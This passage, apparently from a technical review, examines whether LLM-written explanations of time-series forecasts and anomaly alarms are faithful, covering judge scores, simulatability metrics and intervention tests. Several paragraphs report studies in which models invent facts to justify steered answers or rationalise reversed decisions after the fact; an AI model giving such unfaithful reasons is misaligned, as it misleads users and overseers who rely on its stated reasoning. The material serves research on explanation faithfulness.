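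Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the stated reasoning and the forecast agree. The judge received the reasoning, a plot of the recent past and the forecast, and the forecast values, but not the actual outcome. It scored from 1 to 5 how well the forecast matched the reasoning in direction, size and shape. As a control, it also scored forecasts paired with reasoning from a different sample.

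| What the judge compared | Own text | Text from another sample |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a question about a series | 4.72 | 1.45 |
| Forecast | 3.26 | 2.53 |

The gap is very large for questions but modest for forecasts, where the average score is only 3.26. The judge's instructions define a 3 as the right broad direction "but a clearly wrong detail", so this average means the text often misdescribes the forecast it helped to produce.

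Even a perfect score of 5 would not establish faithfulness. If the LLM had attributed the low solar output to a public holiday, the text and the forecast would still have agreed on a low peak, and the judge's instructions don't include checking whether the stated cause had any effect. An explainer that saw only the data and the forecast could score just as well. Agreement is still worth checking, because a text that contradicts the forecast can't be a good explanation of it.

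Zhang and colleagues recognise that a high score could come from after-the-fact rationalisation, and they offer two further pieces of evidence against this. The first is that, for questions, the judge's score was lower when the answer was wrong (4.43) than when it was right (4.90). They argue that rationalisations would support wrong answers just as strongly. This evidence is weak, since 4.43 is still very high and a wrong answer may be harder to defend.

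Their other test is much better. They took the instructions written for the test samples and changed only the sentence about size, replacing it with five alternatives that ranged from a peak at "only a small fraction" of the typical high to one well above it. In 97.0% of cases, the forecast peak was higher with the highest statement than with the lowest, so the forecaster clearly uses the instruction.

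However, the edit changed only the stated height of the peak and left the stated reason, the showers, in place. It shows that "well below the usual level" affects the forecast, but doesn't show whether the mention of showers does. The edited texts also came from an annotator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than from TimeOmni-o1. The annotator had seen the future values when it wrote the training texts, though its prompt prohibited quoting them. Its instructions were therefore unusually reliable, and training on them would have taught the forecaster to follow them closely.

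The forecast can also depend on information that the written reasoning leaves out. Chronos-2 receives the series itself, along with hidden states that cover the encoded series, the event report and the reasoning. A fact from the weather report could therefore lower the forecast without appearing in the rationale. The residual path in a concept model has the same weakness. The full system's average error was only about 6% lower than that of a version trained without any reasoning texts, so most of its accuracy doesn't depend on written reasons.

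### Intrinsic explanation or testimony?

These rationales are intrinsic in the sense that the predicting system writes them itself. They are most credible as explanations when the network can't easily reach the answer without writing out the steps. In the soil example, TimeOmni-o1 listed the drops one by one and counted three, while the version trained without reasoning answered two. Someone who finds a mistake in a written count has probably found out why the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw gains from reasoning in nine of 12 subject areas. In the cases they examined, reasoning helped on questions that needed several steps and hurt on questions that needed a single judgement.

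Other evidence suggests that rationales do contain information about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that LLMs' explanations of their own answers help an observer predict how the models will respond to similar inputs. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models on language tasks and found that larger and more capable ones gave more faithful explanations. They caution that these were common-sense tasks, in which a plausible reason is likely to be the real one.

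The opposing view is that a rationale, like testimony, may well be true but needs support from elsewhere. Part of the argument rests on studies of LLMs' internal activity before they write anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a simple statistical probe could predict the final answer from this activity before the reasoning began. When the researchers pushed the activity towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts to support it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did the same with decisions about whether to use a software tool. Their intervention reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning.

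Such probes can mislead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that a probe did no better than chance 16 tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, but was right 85.7% of the time one token before. The probe may have been detecting a word the model was about to write rather than a decision it had already made. This objection is strong for readings taken just before an answer but weaker for those taken before the reasoning starts. None of these experiments used time series, so it is unknown how often language models settle on a forecast before writing their reasons.

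The training methods are a more direct reason for caution. Time-R1 and TimeOmni-o1 both learned to explain forecasts by training on explanations written with knowledge of the outcome, and Time-R1 would lose no reward for giving a false reason for an accurate forecast. Forecasting is also usually closer to making a single judgement based on hundreds of values than to counting drops, and a paragraph can mention only a few of those values.

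The safer default is therefore to treat a model's stated reasons for a forecast as claims that may be wrong. They are still useful because users can test them. If a rationale cites a holiday, for example, the user can remove the holiday from the input and see whether the forecast changes. Gong and Jiang tested LLMs' reasons this way in TimeLitmus.

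## How are anomalies explained in words?

An operator who receives an alarm may want to know what is unusual about the readings, why the detector flagged them, and what caused them. These questions concern the data, the model and the world, respectively, and a sentence can answer one correctly without answering the others.

A sentence can correctly describe an anomaly without explaining why the detector flagged it or what caused it. Suppose a sensor in a cold store reports the temperature every hour in whole degrees. It reads 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5 and then 9, 9, 9, 9°C, and a detector flags the last four readings. "The reading jumped to 9°C and stayed there for four hours" correctly describes what is unusual. But the detector may flag any reading above 8°C, or it may flag any four identical readings in a row, because readings from a working sensor normally vary. Someone may have turned up the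 thermostat, or the sensor may have jammed while the food stayed cold. An operator needs to know the cause to decide whether to throw the food away.

A detector can also flag a real anomaly for the wrong reason. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared the parts of an image that detectors relied on with the parts that people had marked as anomalous. Every detector relied on the wrong parts in at least some cases, so an explanation may describe a fault accurately without giving the detector's reason for flagging it.

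Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, caused anomalies in a storage system by cutting off disks, disrupting servers and killing software processes, so they knew the cause of each one. They recorded 171 measurements every minute. For three of the best detectors, they then ranked the measurements by how much each contributed to each alarm. The rankings matched the components they had broken barely better than random rankings did.

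The rankings may still have been faithful to the detector. The labels cover only the components the researchers targeted directly, but a failed disk affects other measurements too. A detector that responded to these side effects would score badly even if the ranking described it perfectly. The result does show that knowing what triggered an alarm may not lead an operator to the cause.

LLMs did badly as well. Stanzione and colleagues gave five LLMs with no special training plots, statistics or written descriptions of the series. Most of the models reported an anomaly in almost every series, including the normal ones. Grok was the best at naming an affected measurement, but it was right in only 4% of cases. When told that there was an anomaly and which components it affected, the models identified the type of failure only slightly better.

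### Who finds the anomaly, and who explains it?

Systems built for the task differ in whether the explainer is also the detector. In Lan, Le and colleagues (2025), *AXIS*, the two are separate. The system receives a series, a question and the start and end of the interval to explain, so something else must already have chosen the interval. It then gives an LLM three hints:

1. The values in the interval, written as text. A program expresses each value in standard deviations from the series average, multiplies it by 100 and rounds it, so a reading 1.23 standard deviations above average becomes "123".
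2. A vector for each time step in the interval. An encoder computes these from the whole series, so they can show, for example, that a dip is part of a regular cycle. A small network converts them into the form the LLM uses for words.
3. Eight further vectors that are the same for every series. The system learns them during training, and they convey general information about the task.

Training changes only the small network and the shared vectors, not the LLM. The encoder was first trained to label time steps as normal or anomalous, but Lan and colleagues remove the part that outputs those labels before training the explainer. The text is therefore post-hoc, even if the interval comes from the same encoder. One advantage is that the LLM can answer that a flagged interval is normal, because the training questions include normal intervals for which that is the correct answer.

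SAGE, which Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) present in *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert*, finds the intervals itself. It divides the work among several calls to an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and processes 400 readings at a time:

1. Four analysers each look for one family of anomalies: isolated spikes, lasting changes in level, trend or variability, disrupted cycles, and distorted shapes. Each runs statistical tools on the exact readings and uses the LLM to interpret the results and charts.
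2. A detector combines their findings. For comparison, it also receives similar stretches of normal data into which a program has inserted artificial anomalies. It scores the evidence for each interval from 0 to 100 and discards anything below 50.
3. A supervisor writes a report that gives the location, the likely type of anomaly, the evidence and some suggested checks. Its prompt forbids it to add intervals, types or unsupported causes.

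The analysers' evidence is intrinsic because the detector uses it to choose the intervals. But the detector also receives charts and may report an anomaly that no analyser proposed, so it can decide without relying on their evidence. A separate LLM call writes the report after the detector has chosen the intervals, so the report is closer to a post-hoc summary of the evidence.

Kang and colleagues state that their "diagnosis" does not include a root cause, since a single series can show a shift in level but not the event behind it. The operator can use the suggested checks, such as inspecting the sensor, to look for the cause.

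The third system, VisAnomReasoner, uses a single model to detect and explain anomalies, so its explanations are intrinsic. In *Tiny but Trusted*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2026) trained small vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to read a plot and return an anomalous interval with a few numbered steps of reasoning. However, the published training examples give the interval before the reasoning. If a model follows this order, the reasoning can't have affected its choice of interval.

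Four larger models wrote the training explanations with access to the correct intervals, just as Time-R1's worked examples were written with the answer already known. Another model scored the explanations for clarity, visible support in the plot and consistency with the axes. The researchers combined these scores with one for the accuracy of the interval and kept the best candidate for each series, but none of the scores measures faithfulness.

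Training VisAnomReasoner to write these reasons still improved detection. Its F1 score was 73.9, compared with 61.9 for a version trained on intervals alone. Training on explanations changes the model's parameters, which affects which intervals it chooses, even though it writes each explanation after choosing the interval.

### How accurate are the detectors?

If a system flags the wrong interval, even a well-written explanation will describe normal data as abnormal. SAGE's F1, computed over individual time points, averaged 66.3 across three public datasets. The next best method in the main comparison scored 46.1. In a supplementary comparison, a classical method that removes the trend and seasonal pattern and examines the remainder scored 53.2. SAGE's advantage depends heavily on the LLM. Its score fell to 48.2 with GPT-5.1 in place of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to 10.6 with the much smaller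 Qwen3.5-9B. SAGE is also slow, taking about 80 seconds per window of 400 readings.

A report can point an operator to the right part of a curve and still misdescribe what happened there. Kang and colleagues tested SAGE on 156 artificial anomalies. For changes in a repeating pattern, the relevant analyser found evidence in the right place 97% of the time, but the predicted type matched the true one in only 31% of the detected cases.

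VisAnomReasoner achieved an F1 of 73.9 on 740 test series, compared with 48.3 for the strongest competitor, a classical method called isolation forest. The scoring favoured VisAnomReasoner, because for systems that read plots, the researchers extended every predicted interval by 100 time steps on each side to allow for the difficulty of reading exact positions from an image. Without the extension, 43.8% of VisAnomReasoner's intervals did not overlap with any true anomaly.

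Every series in the original training and test sets also contained an anomaly, so the model had not been trained on any normal series. When Zhou and colleagues added 413 normal series to the training data, the F1 score rose to 81.6. The new version also correctly reported no anomaly in all 247 held-out normal series.

The encoder in AXIS had the best average rank among 12 detectors on nine public datasets, but its AUC was above 96% on two of them and only 52%, barely better than guessing, on another. These figures have little bearing on the quality of its explanations, because the explanation tests gave AXIS the interval to explain.

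### What did the human raters judge?

All three teams asked people to rate explanations, but the raters worked from different information.

| System | Raters | Material | Shown with the explanations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXIS | Two experts for each question | 140 questions about given intervals | The plot, the interval and the expected answer | Best average rank of six systems on all three question types |
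| SAGE | 10 people with technical experience | 25 series, each with outputs from four systems | The series and the true and predicted intervals | 4.18 out of 5 on average, against 3.47 for the next best system |
| VisAnomReasoner | Six volunteers | 25 plots and 50 explanations | The plot and the true and predicted intervals | Rated above the untrained base model in 104 of 112 paired comparisons |

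SAGE's study produced 250 evaluator–sample pairs, and Kang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 against each competitor. They warn readers not to rely on these p-values, because the test treats the pairs as independent. One evaluator who likes SAGE's style of report contributes 25 favourable pairs, and one series that suits SAGE contributes 10. The averages for individual evaluators are more informative: nine of the 10 gave SAGE the highest overall score, and the tenth rated it level with LLMAD, an earlier LLM-based detector. The result therefore doesn't depend on one or two people who strongly favoured SAGE.

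The ratings also depend on both detection and explanation, since the evaluators could see whether SAGE had found the true interval. One of the four criteria, accuracy, was entirely about detection. SAGE's lead over LLMAD was smallest on accuracy (4.17 against 3.77) and largest on usefulness (4.18 against 3.07), so the reports probably contributed something beyond better detection. The study didn't measure how much. Giving the evaluators different explanations of the same detected interval would have isolated the effect of the explanations.

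VisAnomReasoner's raters also saw both intervals. They judged whether the claims were visible in the plot, whether the anomaly type was right, whether the text avoided unsupported claims, and whether it gave enough detail to justify the decision. Zhou and colleagues present the study as a test of "explanation faithfulness", but these criteria measure factual correctness and plausibility instead.

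The improvement over the base model was large, averaging 1.85 points on a five-point scale, but the base model's own average ratings were low, between 1.75 and 2.27. These comparisons also reuse the same raters and plots, and Zhou and colleagues describe no adjustment for this in their confidence interval of 1.66 to 2.05. When they had GPT-4o compare the explanations for all 740 test series, it preferred VisAnomReasoner's in 69.6% of cases, compared with 92.9% for the human raters. The raters may have been more decisive because they could see the true anomaly interval.

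For AXIS, the raters compared each answer with an expected answer written by an LLM, and the expected answers could be wrong. One published example describes "five elevated values" of 2.26, 2.05, 2.05, 2.05 and 0.71 in a series whose normal level is about 0.7. The last value is normal, so a system that correctly counted four would have disagreed with the expected answer.

Lan and colleagues also used an LLM judge, which they instructed to ignore errors in an event's time step. It scored AXIS only slightly higher on multiple-choice questions than GPT-4o given a plot (4.19 against 4.09), and the difference was not statistically significant.

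### Replacing the cited segment

Testing whether an explanation is faithful to a detector requires running the detector again. If the detector flagged a recording because of a particular segment, replacing that segment with normal data should lower the anomaly score. In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) ran this test on sound recordings of an industrial wood planer, in which boards sometimes break, get stuck or have an uneven thickness.

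Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each recording and then rebuilds it. The researchers trained it only on normal recordings, so it should rebuild unfamiliar sounds less accurately. The difference between the recording and the rebuilt version is the anomaly score. The test has three steps:

1. An attribution method marks the parts of the recording that contributed most to the score.
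2. A program replaces those parts with the autoencoder's rebuilt version, which should be closer to a normal sound.
3. The autoencoder processes the edited recording, and the program compares the new score with the old one.

The faithfulness score is

$$FF=\max\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Error}(\hat X_2,X_2)}{\mathrm{Error}(\hat X_1,X_1)},\;0\right)$$

where *X*<sub>1</sub> is the original recording, *X*<sub>2</sub> is the edited one, and a hat marks the autoencoder's rebuilt version of each. If the error falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the faithfulness score is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.6. If the marked parts had no effect on the detector, the error stays about the same and the score is close to 0.

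Elrashid and colleagues compared a standard autoencoder with a masked one, which learns by filling in hidden patches of the recording. All six attribution methods gave more faithful explanations for the masked autoencoder. It detected anomalies slightly less well, with an average AUC of 0.864 against 0.885 over five training runs, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

The error map, which marks where the rebuilt version differs most from the recording, was the most faithful method overall. The test favours this method because it replaces those same places with the rebuilt version. That is partly fair, since the anomaly score is the average of these differences.

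One version of the test has a more serious limitation. It replaced only segments that overlapped with those experts had marked as anomalous, so it could not reveal whether the detector was responding to something elsewhere in the recording, such as a background hum. The other version replaced individual moments without this restriction.

The researchers tested highlighted regions, but the same method works for a sentence that cites an interval. A tester would replace the interval, rerun the detector and, as a control, do the same with an equally long interval elsewhere. This would confirm that the detector used the interval, but not that it used the property named in the sentence. The two possible detectors in the cold store illustrate the difference:

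| Last four readings (°C) | Detector that flags readings above 8°C | Detector that flags four identical readings |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9, 9 (original) | Alarm | Alarm |
| 4, 5, 4, 5 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | No alarm | Alarm |
| 9, 10, 9, 10 | Alarm | No alarm |

Replacing the readings with a normal stretch stops both detectors from flagging an anomaly, so this test can't show whether the jump in temperature was the reason. To find out, the tester has to either lower the readings but keep them identical to one another, or keep them high but let them vary.

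None of the papers on the three language systems reports a segment-replacement test, although TSXplain, the template-based system from 2019, did include one. The nearest experiment with AXIS removes the vector for one time step and measures how much less likely the LLM becomes to write the expected explanation. This tests what the explanation depends on, but not what the alarm depends on. The direction of the results is also unclear, because the published formula gives a negative score when removing a vector makes the expected explanation less likely, while the paper interprets positive scores that way.

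Kang and colleagues removed whole components of SAGE and measured detection again. Without the statistical tools, its F1 fell from 79.7 to 34.8 on the Yahoo dataset, but only from 58.1 to 56.1 on WSD, a dataset of web-service measurements. When a report on a WSD anomaly cites a statistical test, that test may therefore have made little difference to the decision. Only an experiment on that particular interval could show whether it did.

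Such a test would be easy to run on SAGE because it already scores each interval. VisAnomReasoner returns only intervals, so a tester would check whether it still flags the edited one. For AXIS, the tester would have to rerun the detector that supplied the interval.

Changing the prompt is easier than editing the data, but it is a weaker test. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reports an experiment with prompts about what anomalies would occur without a named part of the scene. When the prompt excluded the earthquake from one video, the explanation changed from a car accident to a normal street scene, but excluding the wind from another video did not change the anomaly described. The anomaly score hardly changed in either case, so the explanation can change without a matching change in the score. However, the earthquake was still in the footage, so the experiment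 can't show whether the score depended on it.

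## Can a reader use the explanation to predict what the model will do?

An operator who understands why a detector flagged one stretch of readings should be able to guess whether it would flag another. This standard is called simulatability, and it also applies to forecasts. XForecast, by Aksu and colleagues, introduces two metrics to measure it.

### Direct and synthetic simulatability

Direct simulatability uses the series that the explanation is about:

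1. The black-box model forecasts the next few values of the series.
2. The explainer receives the series and the forecast and writes an explanation.
3. A reader receives the series and the explanation, but not the forecast, and predicts the forecast.
4. A program measures the distance between the reader's prediction and the model's forecast.

A smaller distance between the reader's prediction and the model's forecast means a better explanation. The forecast's own accuracy doesn't count, so a reader who exactly predicts a very inaccurate forecast still gets a perfect score.

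An explanation could do well on this test by fitting one series and nothing else. Synthetic simulatability therefore repeats the test on a new series:

1. The model makes a forecast and the explainer explains it, as before.
2. GPT-4 reads the explanation and writes a short Python function that generates a new series to match it.
3. The model forecasts the new series.
4. The reader receives the new series and the old explanation, and predicts the new forecast.
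5. A program measures the distance between the two.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, someone predicts a model's output from the input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they see the original input, output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered input. The direct metric uses forward simulation. The synthetic metric is closer to counterfactual simulation, but its reader sees neither the original series nor the original forecast.

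For the distance, Aksu and colleagues use the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), because their series have very different scales. In the version that runs from 0 to 2, which fits the published scores, it is

$$\mathrm{sMAPE}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\frac{2\,|f'_t-f_t|}{|f_t|+|f'_t|}$$

where *f<sub>t</sub>* is the model's forecast for step *t*, *f′<sub>t</sub>* is the reader's prediction of it, and *k* is the number of steps. Take the earlier series that fell from 50 to 44 in steps of 2, with a forecast of 43 and 42. A reader with no explanation might continue the line to 42 and 40, for an sMAPE of 0.036. After reading that the decline will continue "at a gentler pace", the same reader might guess 43.5 and 43, which halves the error to 0.018.

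GPT-4 was used in place of human readers because testing people is slow and expensive. It received the series as a row of numbers and predicted the values that came next. When there was an explanation, it was first rewritten, using a separate prompt, as two or three sentences of advice for someone forecasting the same series. GPT-4 then received this advice as a "forecast tip".

### How much of the gain came from the right explanation?

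The 2024 experiment used yearly series from three public collections, Tourism, M3 and M1, because LLMs forecast long sequences badly. There were five forecasters: the statistical methods ARIMA and ETS, and the neural networks DeepAR, PatchTST and Moirai. GPT-4 predicted their forecasts under four conditions:

- with no explanation
- with an explanation of the actual forecast
- with an explanation that the same system had written for a random forecast
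- with an instruction to predict one constant value for every step.

The constant was too easy to beat. Its error was almost always between 1.97 and 2.00. If the model forecasts 100, an error of 1.98 means the constant was about 0.5 or about 20,000. Repeating the last observed value would have been much harder to beat.

The random forecast is a better control. These are the errors for DeepAR on the Tourism data:

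| Metric | No explanation | Explanation of a random forecast | Explanation of the actual forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (probably) | 0.487 | 0.287 | 0.205 |
| Synthetic (probably) | 0.455 | 0.341 | 0.291 |

The labels are uncertain because the paper's main results table gives 0.455, 0.341 and 0.291 as the direct errors, while its appendix gives them as the synthetic ones. The appendix is probably right, because a separate comparison of explainers reports a direct error of 0.198 for the same data, forecaster and explainer. That is close to the appendix's direct error of 0.205 but not to the main table's 0.291.

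The main finding is the same under either labelling. The share of the improvement that the wrong explanation achieved was

$$\frac{0.487-0.287}{0.487-0.205}\approx 0.71\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.455-0.341}{0.455-0.291}\approx 0.70$$

An explanation of a forecast that DeepAR never made was therefore about 70% as helpful as the right one. Across the 15 combinations of dataset and forecaster, the wrong explanation was 43% to 92% as helpful as the right one on the probable synthetic metric. On the probable direct metric, it was at least 68% as helpful in 13 of them. In the other two, PatchTST and ARIMA on the M1 data, GPT-4's predictions were worse with the wrong explanation than with none.

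Aksu and colleagues attribute the benefit of wrong explanations to the explainer's design, which was meant to aid forecasting. Its hints about how to continue the series are useful whatever the model forecast. Most of the improvement in the score therefore comes from general forecasting advice. Even the remaining 30% may overstate what the right explanation adds, since a false description of the forecast can mislead the reader. Advice that didn't mention the forecast might have improved the score more than the wrong explanations did.

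The right explanation had the lowest sMAPE in all 15 combinations on both metrics, though sometimes by a small margin. For Moirai on Tourism, the probable direct errors were 0.387 with the right explanation and 0.388 with the wrong one. On another error measure in the appendix, the wrong explanation had a slightly lower error.

The probable direct errors on Tourism were much lower for ARIMA (0.071) and ETS (0.088) than for Moirai. This may be because the ARIMA and ETS forecasts are easier to describe. A reader who is told that a forecast is "flat" knows nearly everything about it if it is a flat line, but much less if it is jagged. Aksu and colleagues suggest instead that simple statistical models are easier to explain, which is less likely because their explainer receives almost no information about how any of the models work.

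The paper also compares five LLMs as explainers. GPT-4's explanations usually helped the reader most, but the reader was also GPT-4 and may have predicted better from explanations in its own style. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in most comparisons. The paper concludes that numerical reasoning matters more than size, which is plausible but based on very few models.

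### The choice of reader

Before the main experiment, Aksu and colleagues tried Llama-3 as the reader on the M1 data:

| Reader | Explanation | DeepAR | PatchTST | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 0.467 | 0.453 | 0.403 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.137 | 0.207 | 0.087 |
| Llama-3 | No | 0.190 | 0.258 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3 | Yes | 0.183 | 0.271 | 0.160 |

Llama-3 hardly benefited from the explanations, and did slightly worse with them on PatchTST, so the researchers judged it unsuitable and used GPT-4. This makes sense for ranking explanations, since a reader that can't use any of them won't do better with good ones than with bad ones. But the experiment can't show that explanations help readers in general, because the researchers chose a reader that the explanations helped.

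Without an explanation, Llama-3's predictions were already much closer to the forecasts than GPT-4's were, so part of GPT-4's large improvement was catching up with what Llama-3 could do without one. That may be why almost any relevant text helped GPT-4.

More recent work on language tasks also found that how much an explanation helps depends on the reader. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had LLMs predict how another LLM would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions. Seeing that LLM's explanation of its original answer raised accuracy by about 0.30 for a weaker reader, but only about 0.15 for a stronger one, which could already predict more of the answers without the explanation.

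A reader can also ignore the explanation and just do the task. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this with text classifiers. They picked examples so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half, so a reader who always gave the correct label would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, LLM readers given only a task description and the class names matched the classifier more than 70% of the time, so they must have shared at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed the readers' predictions only a little, and telling them to simulate the classifier generally made their predictions worse. The readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones may behave differently.

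A reader who is good at forecasting will often predict something close to the model's forecast without knowing anything about the model. Poché and colleagues recommend using several LLM readers and testing more on cases where the model is wrong. For a forecasting model, the most informative series would be those where its forecast differs from what the reader would have predicted without the explanation.

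### The human study

Aksu and colleagues used 20 examples to check their metrics against people. They counted an explanation as useful if it brought GPT-4's prediction closer to the model's forecast, and chose only examples on which the direct and synthetic metrics agreed. They describe the participants as daily English speakers but do not say how many there were.

In the first part, participants drew their own forecast for each series, then read the explanation and drew the forecast again. Explanations that scored as useful on the metrics improved accuracy by 5% on average, and the others reduced it by 11%. In the second part, participants saw the model's forecast and labelled each explanation as useful or not useful.

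The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.42 for the drawings and 0.58 for the labels. If half of the examples were in each class, this is agreement on 71% and 79% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

This is moderate support for the metrics, but selecting the examples in advance probably made it look stronger. The study left out explanations that help on the original series but fail on a new one, and those cases would show which metric to trust. The labels in the second part are also weak evidence of simulatability, because someone who can already see the forecast may only check whether the text describes it well. The study also didn't include explanations of random forecasts, so it is unknown whether general advice would have helped people as much as it helped GPT-4.

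Larger tests with people are possible. *TSFeatLIME* reports a study where 160 participants tried to predict a time-series forecaster's output. *Evaluating explainability of time series models* measured forward simulatability with 14 control-room operators at two industrial sites.

### Does the explanation give away the answer?

The main objection to direct simulatability is that an explainer can do well just by describing the forecast. For example, "The next two values will be 43 and 42" would give an error of zero without explaining the forecast.

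In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a reader could work out a language model's answer from a written explanation alone, without the question. For explanations written by people, the reader could do so about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. Hase and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, since a good reason often implies its conclusion, but an evaluation has to separate it from the other ways an explanation helps.

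Their metric first measures how much the explanation improves the reader's accuracy compared with seeing only the question. It computes this gain separately for explanations that give away the answer and those that don't, and averages the two:

$$\mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{gain}_{\text{leaking}}+\mathrm{gain}_{\text{not leaking}})$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations give away the answer and raise accuracy by 30 percentage points, while the other 20 raise it by 5. The overall gain is 25 points, but the adjusted score is 17.5.

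XForecast's explainer is not allowed to mention specific numbers, which prevents the crudest leaks, but it can still describe the forecast's shape. In the example where ARIMA forecast a nearly flat line after a steep fall, the explanation mentioned the "rather flat trajectory in the forecast", and GPT-4's error in predicting that forecast dropped from 1.04 to 0.04. GPT-4 didn't need to learn anything about ARIMA to improve this much. Rewriting explanations as forecasting tips makes the problem worse, because the reader then gets something close to an instruction about what to predict.

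The synthetic metric meets the objection in part, as the earlier Rule A (repeat the value from two steps before) and Rule B (subtract the last value from 210) show. Suppose the explanation is "the series alternates between two levels, and the forecast continues the pattern", and the reader follows it:

| Series | Reader | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 110, 100, 110, 100 (original) | 110 | 110 | 110 |
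| 30, 50, 30, 50, 30 | 50 | 50 | 180 |
| 100, 110, 100, 110, 104 | 110 | 110 | 106 |

The explanation gets a perfect score for both rules on the original series. On the second series, which GPT-4 might generate from the explanation, the reader's prediction is badly wrong for Rule B. An explanation that only gave the answer as 110 would fail on this series for both rules. The synthetic test can therefore detect an explanation that merely repeats the old forecast, and one that misdescribes an unusual model like Rule B.

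It is much less likely to distinguish between two sensible forecasters. GPT-4 generates each new series to fit the explanation, so it is unlikely to produce one like the third, which breaks the pattern. The prompt also tells GPT-4 to make the last steps of the new series, which stand for the forecast period, fit the explanation, and the published algorithm has no step that removes them before the model makes its forecast. If the explanation describes a levelling off, the new series will probably end with a level stretch. Almost any forecaster would extend that stretch, and a reader told to expect levelling off would predict the same. The explanation would then score well for nearly every model, including ones that work in completely different ways.

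### Newer versions of the test

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a test that mostly prevents explanations from helping just by leaking the model's answer. An LLM answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Other LLMs then predict its answer for a different patient from the same dataset whose profile differs in at most two features. They make predictions with and without the explanation but see the original answer in both cases, so an explanation that merely repeats the answer gives them nothing new.

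The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where Acc is the readers' accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, NSG is 25%. Across 18 LLMs, five readers and 7,000 pairs of cases, it ranged from 11% to 37%. Between about 6% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five readers made the wrong prediction.

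As a stronger control than XForecast's random forecasts, the experiment also gave readers explanations by other LLMs that had given the same answer as the one under test. These explanations could justify the answer equally well, but their writers had no access to the first LLM's reasons, much like an explainer that sees only the data and the forecast. The LLMs' explanations of their own answers were consistently more helpful, even when the other LLMs were more capable. This is good evidence that the LLMs' own explanations contained information about the particular model, at least for yes-or-no decisions about short profiles.

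Longer outputs may be harder to predict. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) found that explanations let readers reliably predict how an LLM would summarise news, but not what medical suggestions it would make.

The same design could work for forecasts. A tester would show the reader one series with its forecast, with or without the explanation, and ask the reader to predict the model's forecast for a similar real series. A useful extra control would replace the explanation with a plain description of the first forecast that gives no reasons. Poché and colleagues show why this kind of control is needed. When they hid the class names from readers, an "explanation" that only named the predicted class beat every real concept-based method.

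Lukassen and colleagues ran a similar test on a real forecaster. They took 60 weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use and changed each forecast's three most influential inputs, for example by raising or lowering an earlier week's use by 25%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then predicted whether the new forecast would be higher, lower or within 5% of the original. The two models were right in 53.3% of cases when given only the original attributions and in 57.9% when also given a written explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Always answering "higher" would have been right in 46.7% of cases.

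In another experiment, the two LLMs estimated how large the forecast's error was. They were right in 45.0% of cases without a written explanation, 47.9% with the one written for that week and 45.8% with one written for a different week. The researchers class this task as forward simulatability, but the LLMs already had the forecast, so the task measures how well they could judge its error rather than how well they could predict the forecast itself.

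The readers in both experiments also had the table of attributions, which the text largely paraphrased. The results therefore suggest that prose adds little for an LLM that can already read the table. Neither experiment tested readers who had the text without the table, as most lay readers would.

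## Does the prediction change when the stated reason changes?

In an intervention test, the tester changes whatever the explanation gives as the reason, runs the model again, and checks whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. Unlike a simulatability test, this does not require a reader.

Suppose an LLM receives the city's electricity use and a note that Monday is a public holiday, and writes, "The holiday will lower use. Forecast: 55." The tester can delete the holiday from the input and let the LLM start again. Alternatively, the tester can leave the input alone, edit the rationale so that it denies any effect of the holiday, and let the LLM continue from the edited text to a new number. Deleting the holiday tests whether the holiday matters to the forecast, and editing the rationale tests whether the sentence about it matters. The results can differ:

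| Holiday deleted from the input | Holiday's effect denied in the rationale | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast moves | Forecast moves | The holiday matters, at least partly through the written text. |
| Forecast moves | Forecast stays | The holiday matters, but the LLM takes it straight from the input. |
| Forecast stays | Forecast moves | The LLM follows what it has written, but would have forecast 55 without the holiday. |
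| Forecast stays | Forecast stays | Nothing suggests that the holiday mattered. |

The third result can easily arise. Without the holiday, the LLM might cite mild weather instead and still arrive at 55.

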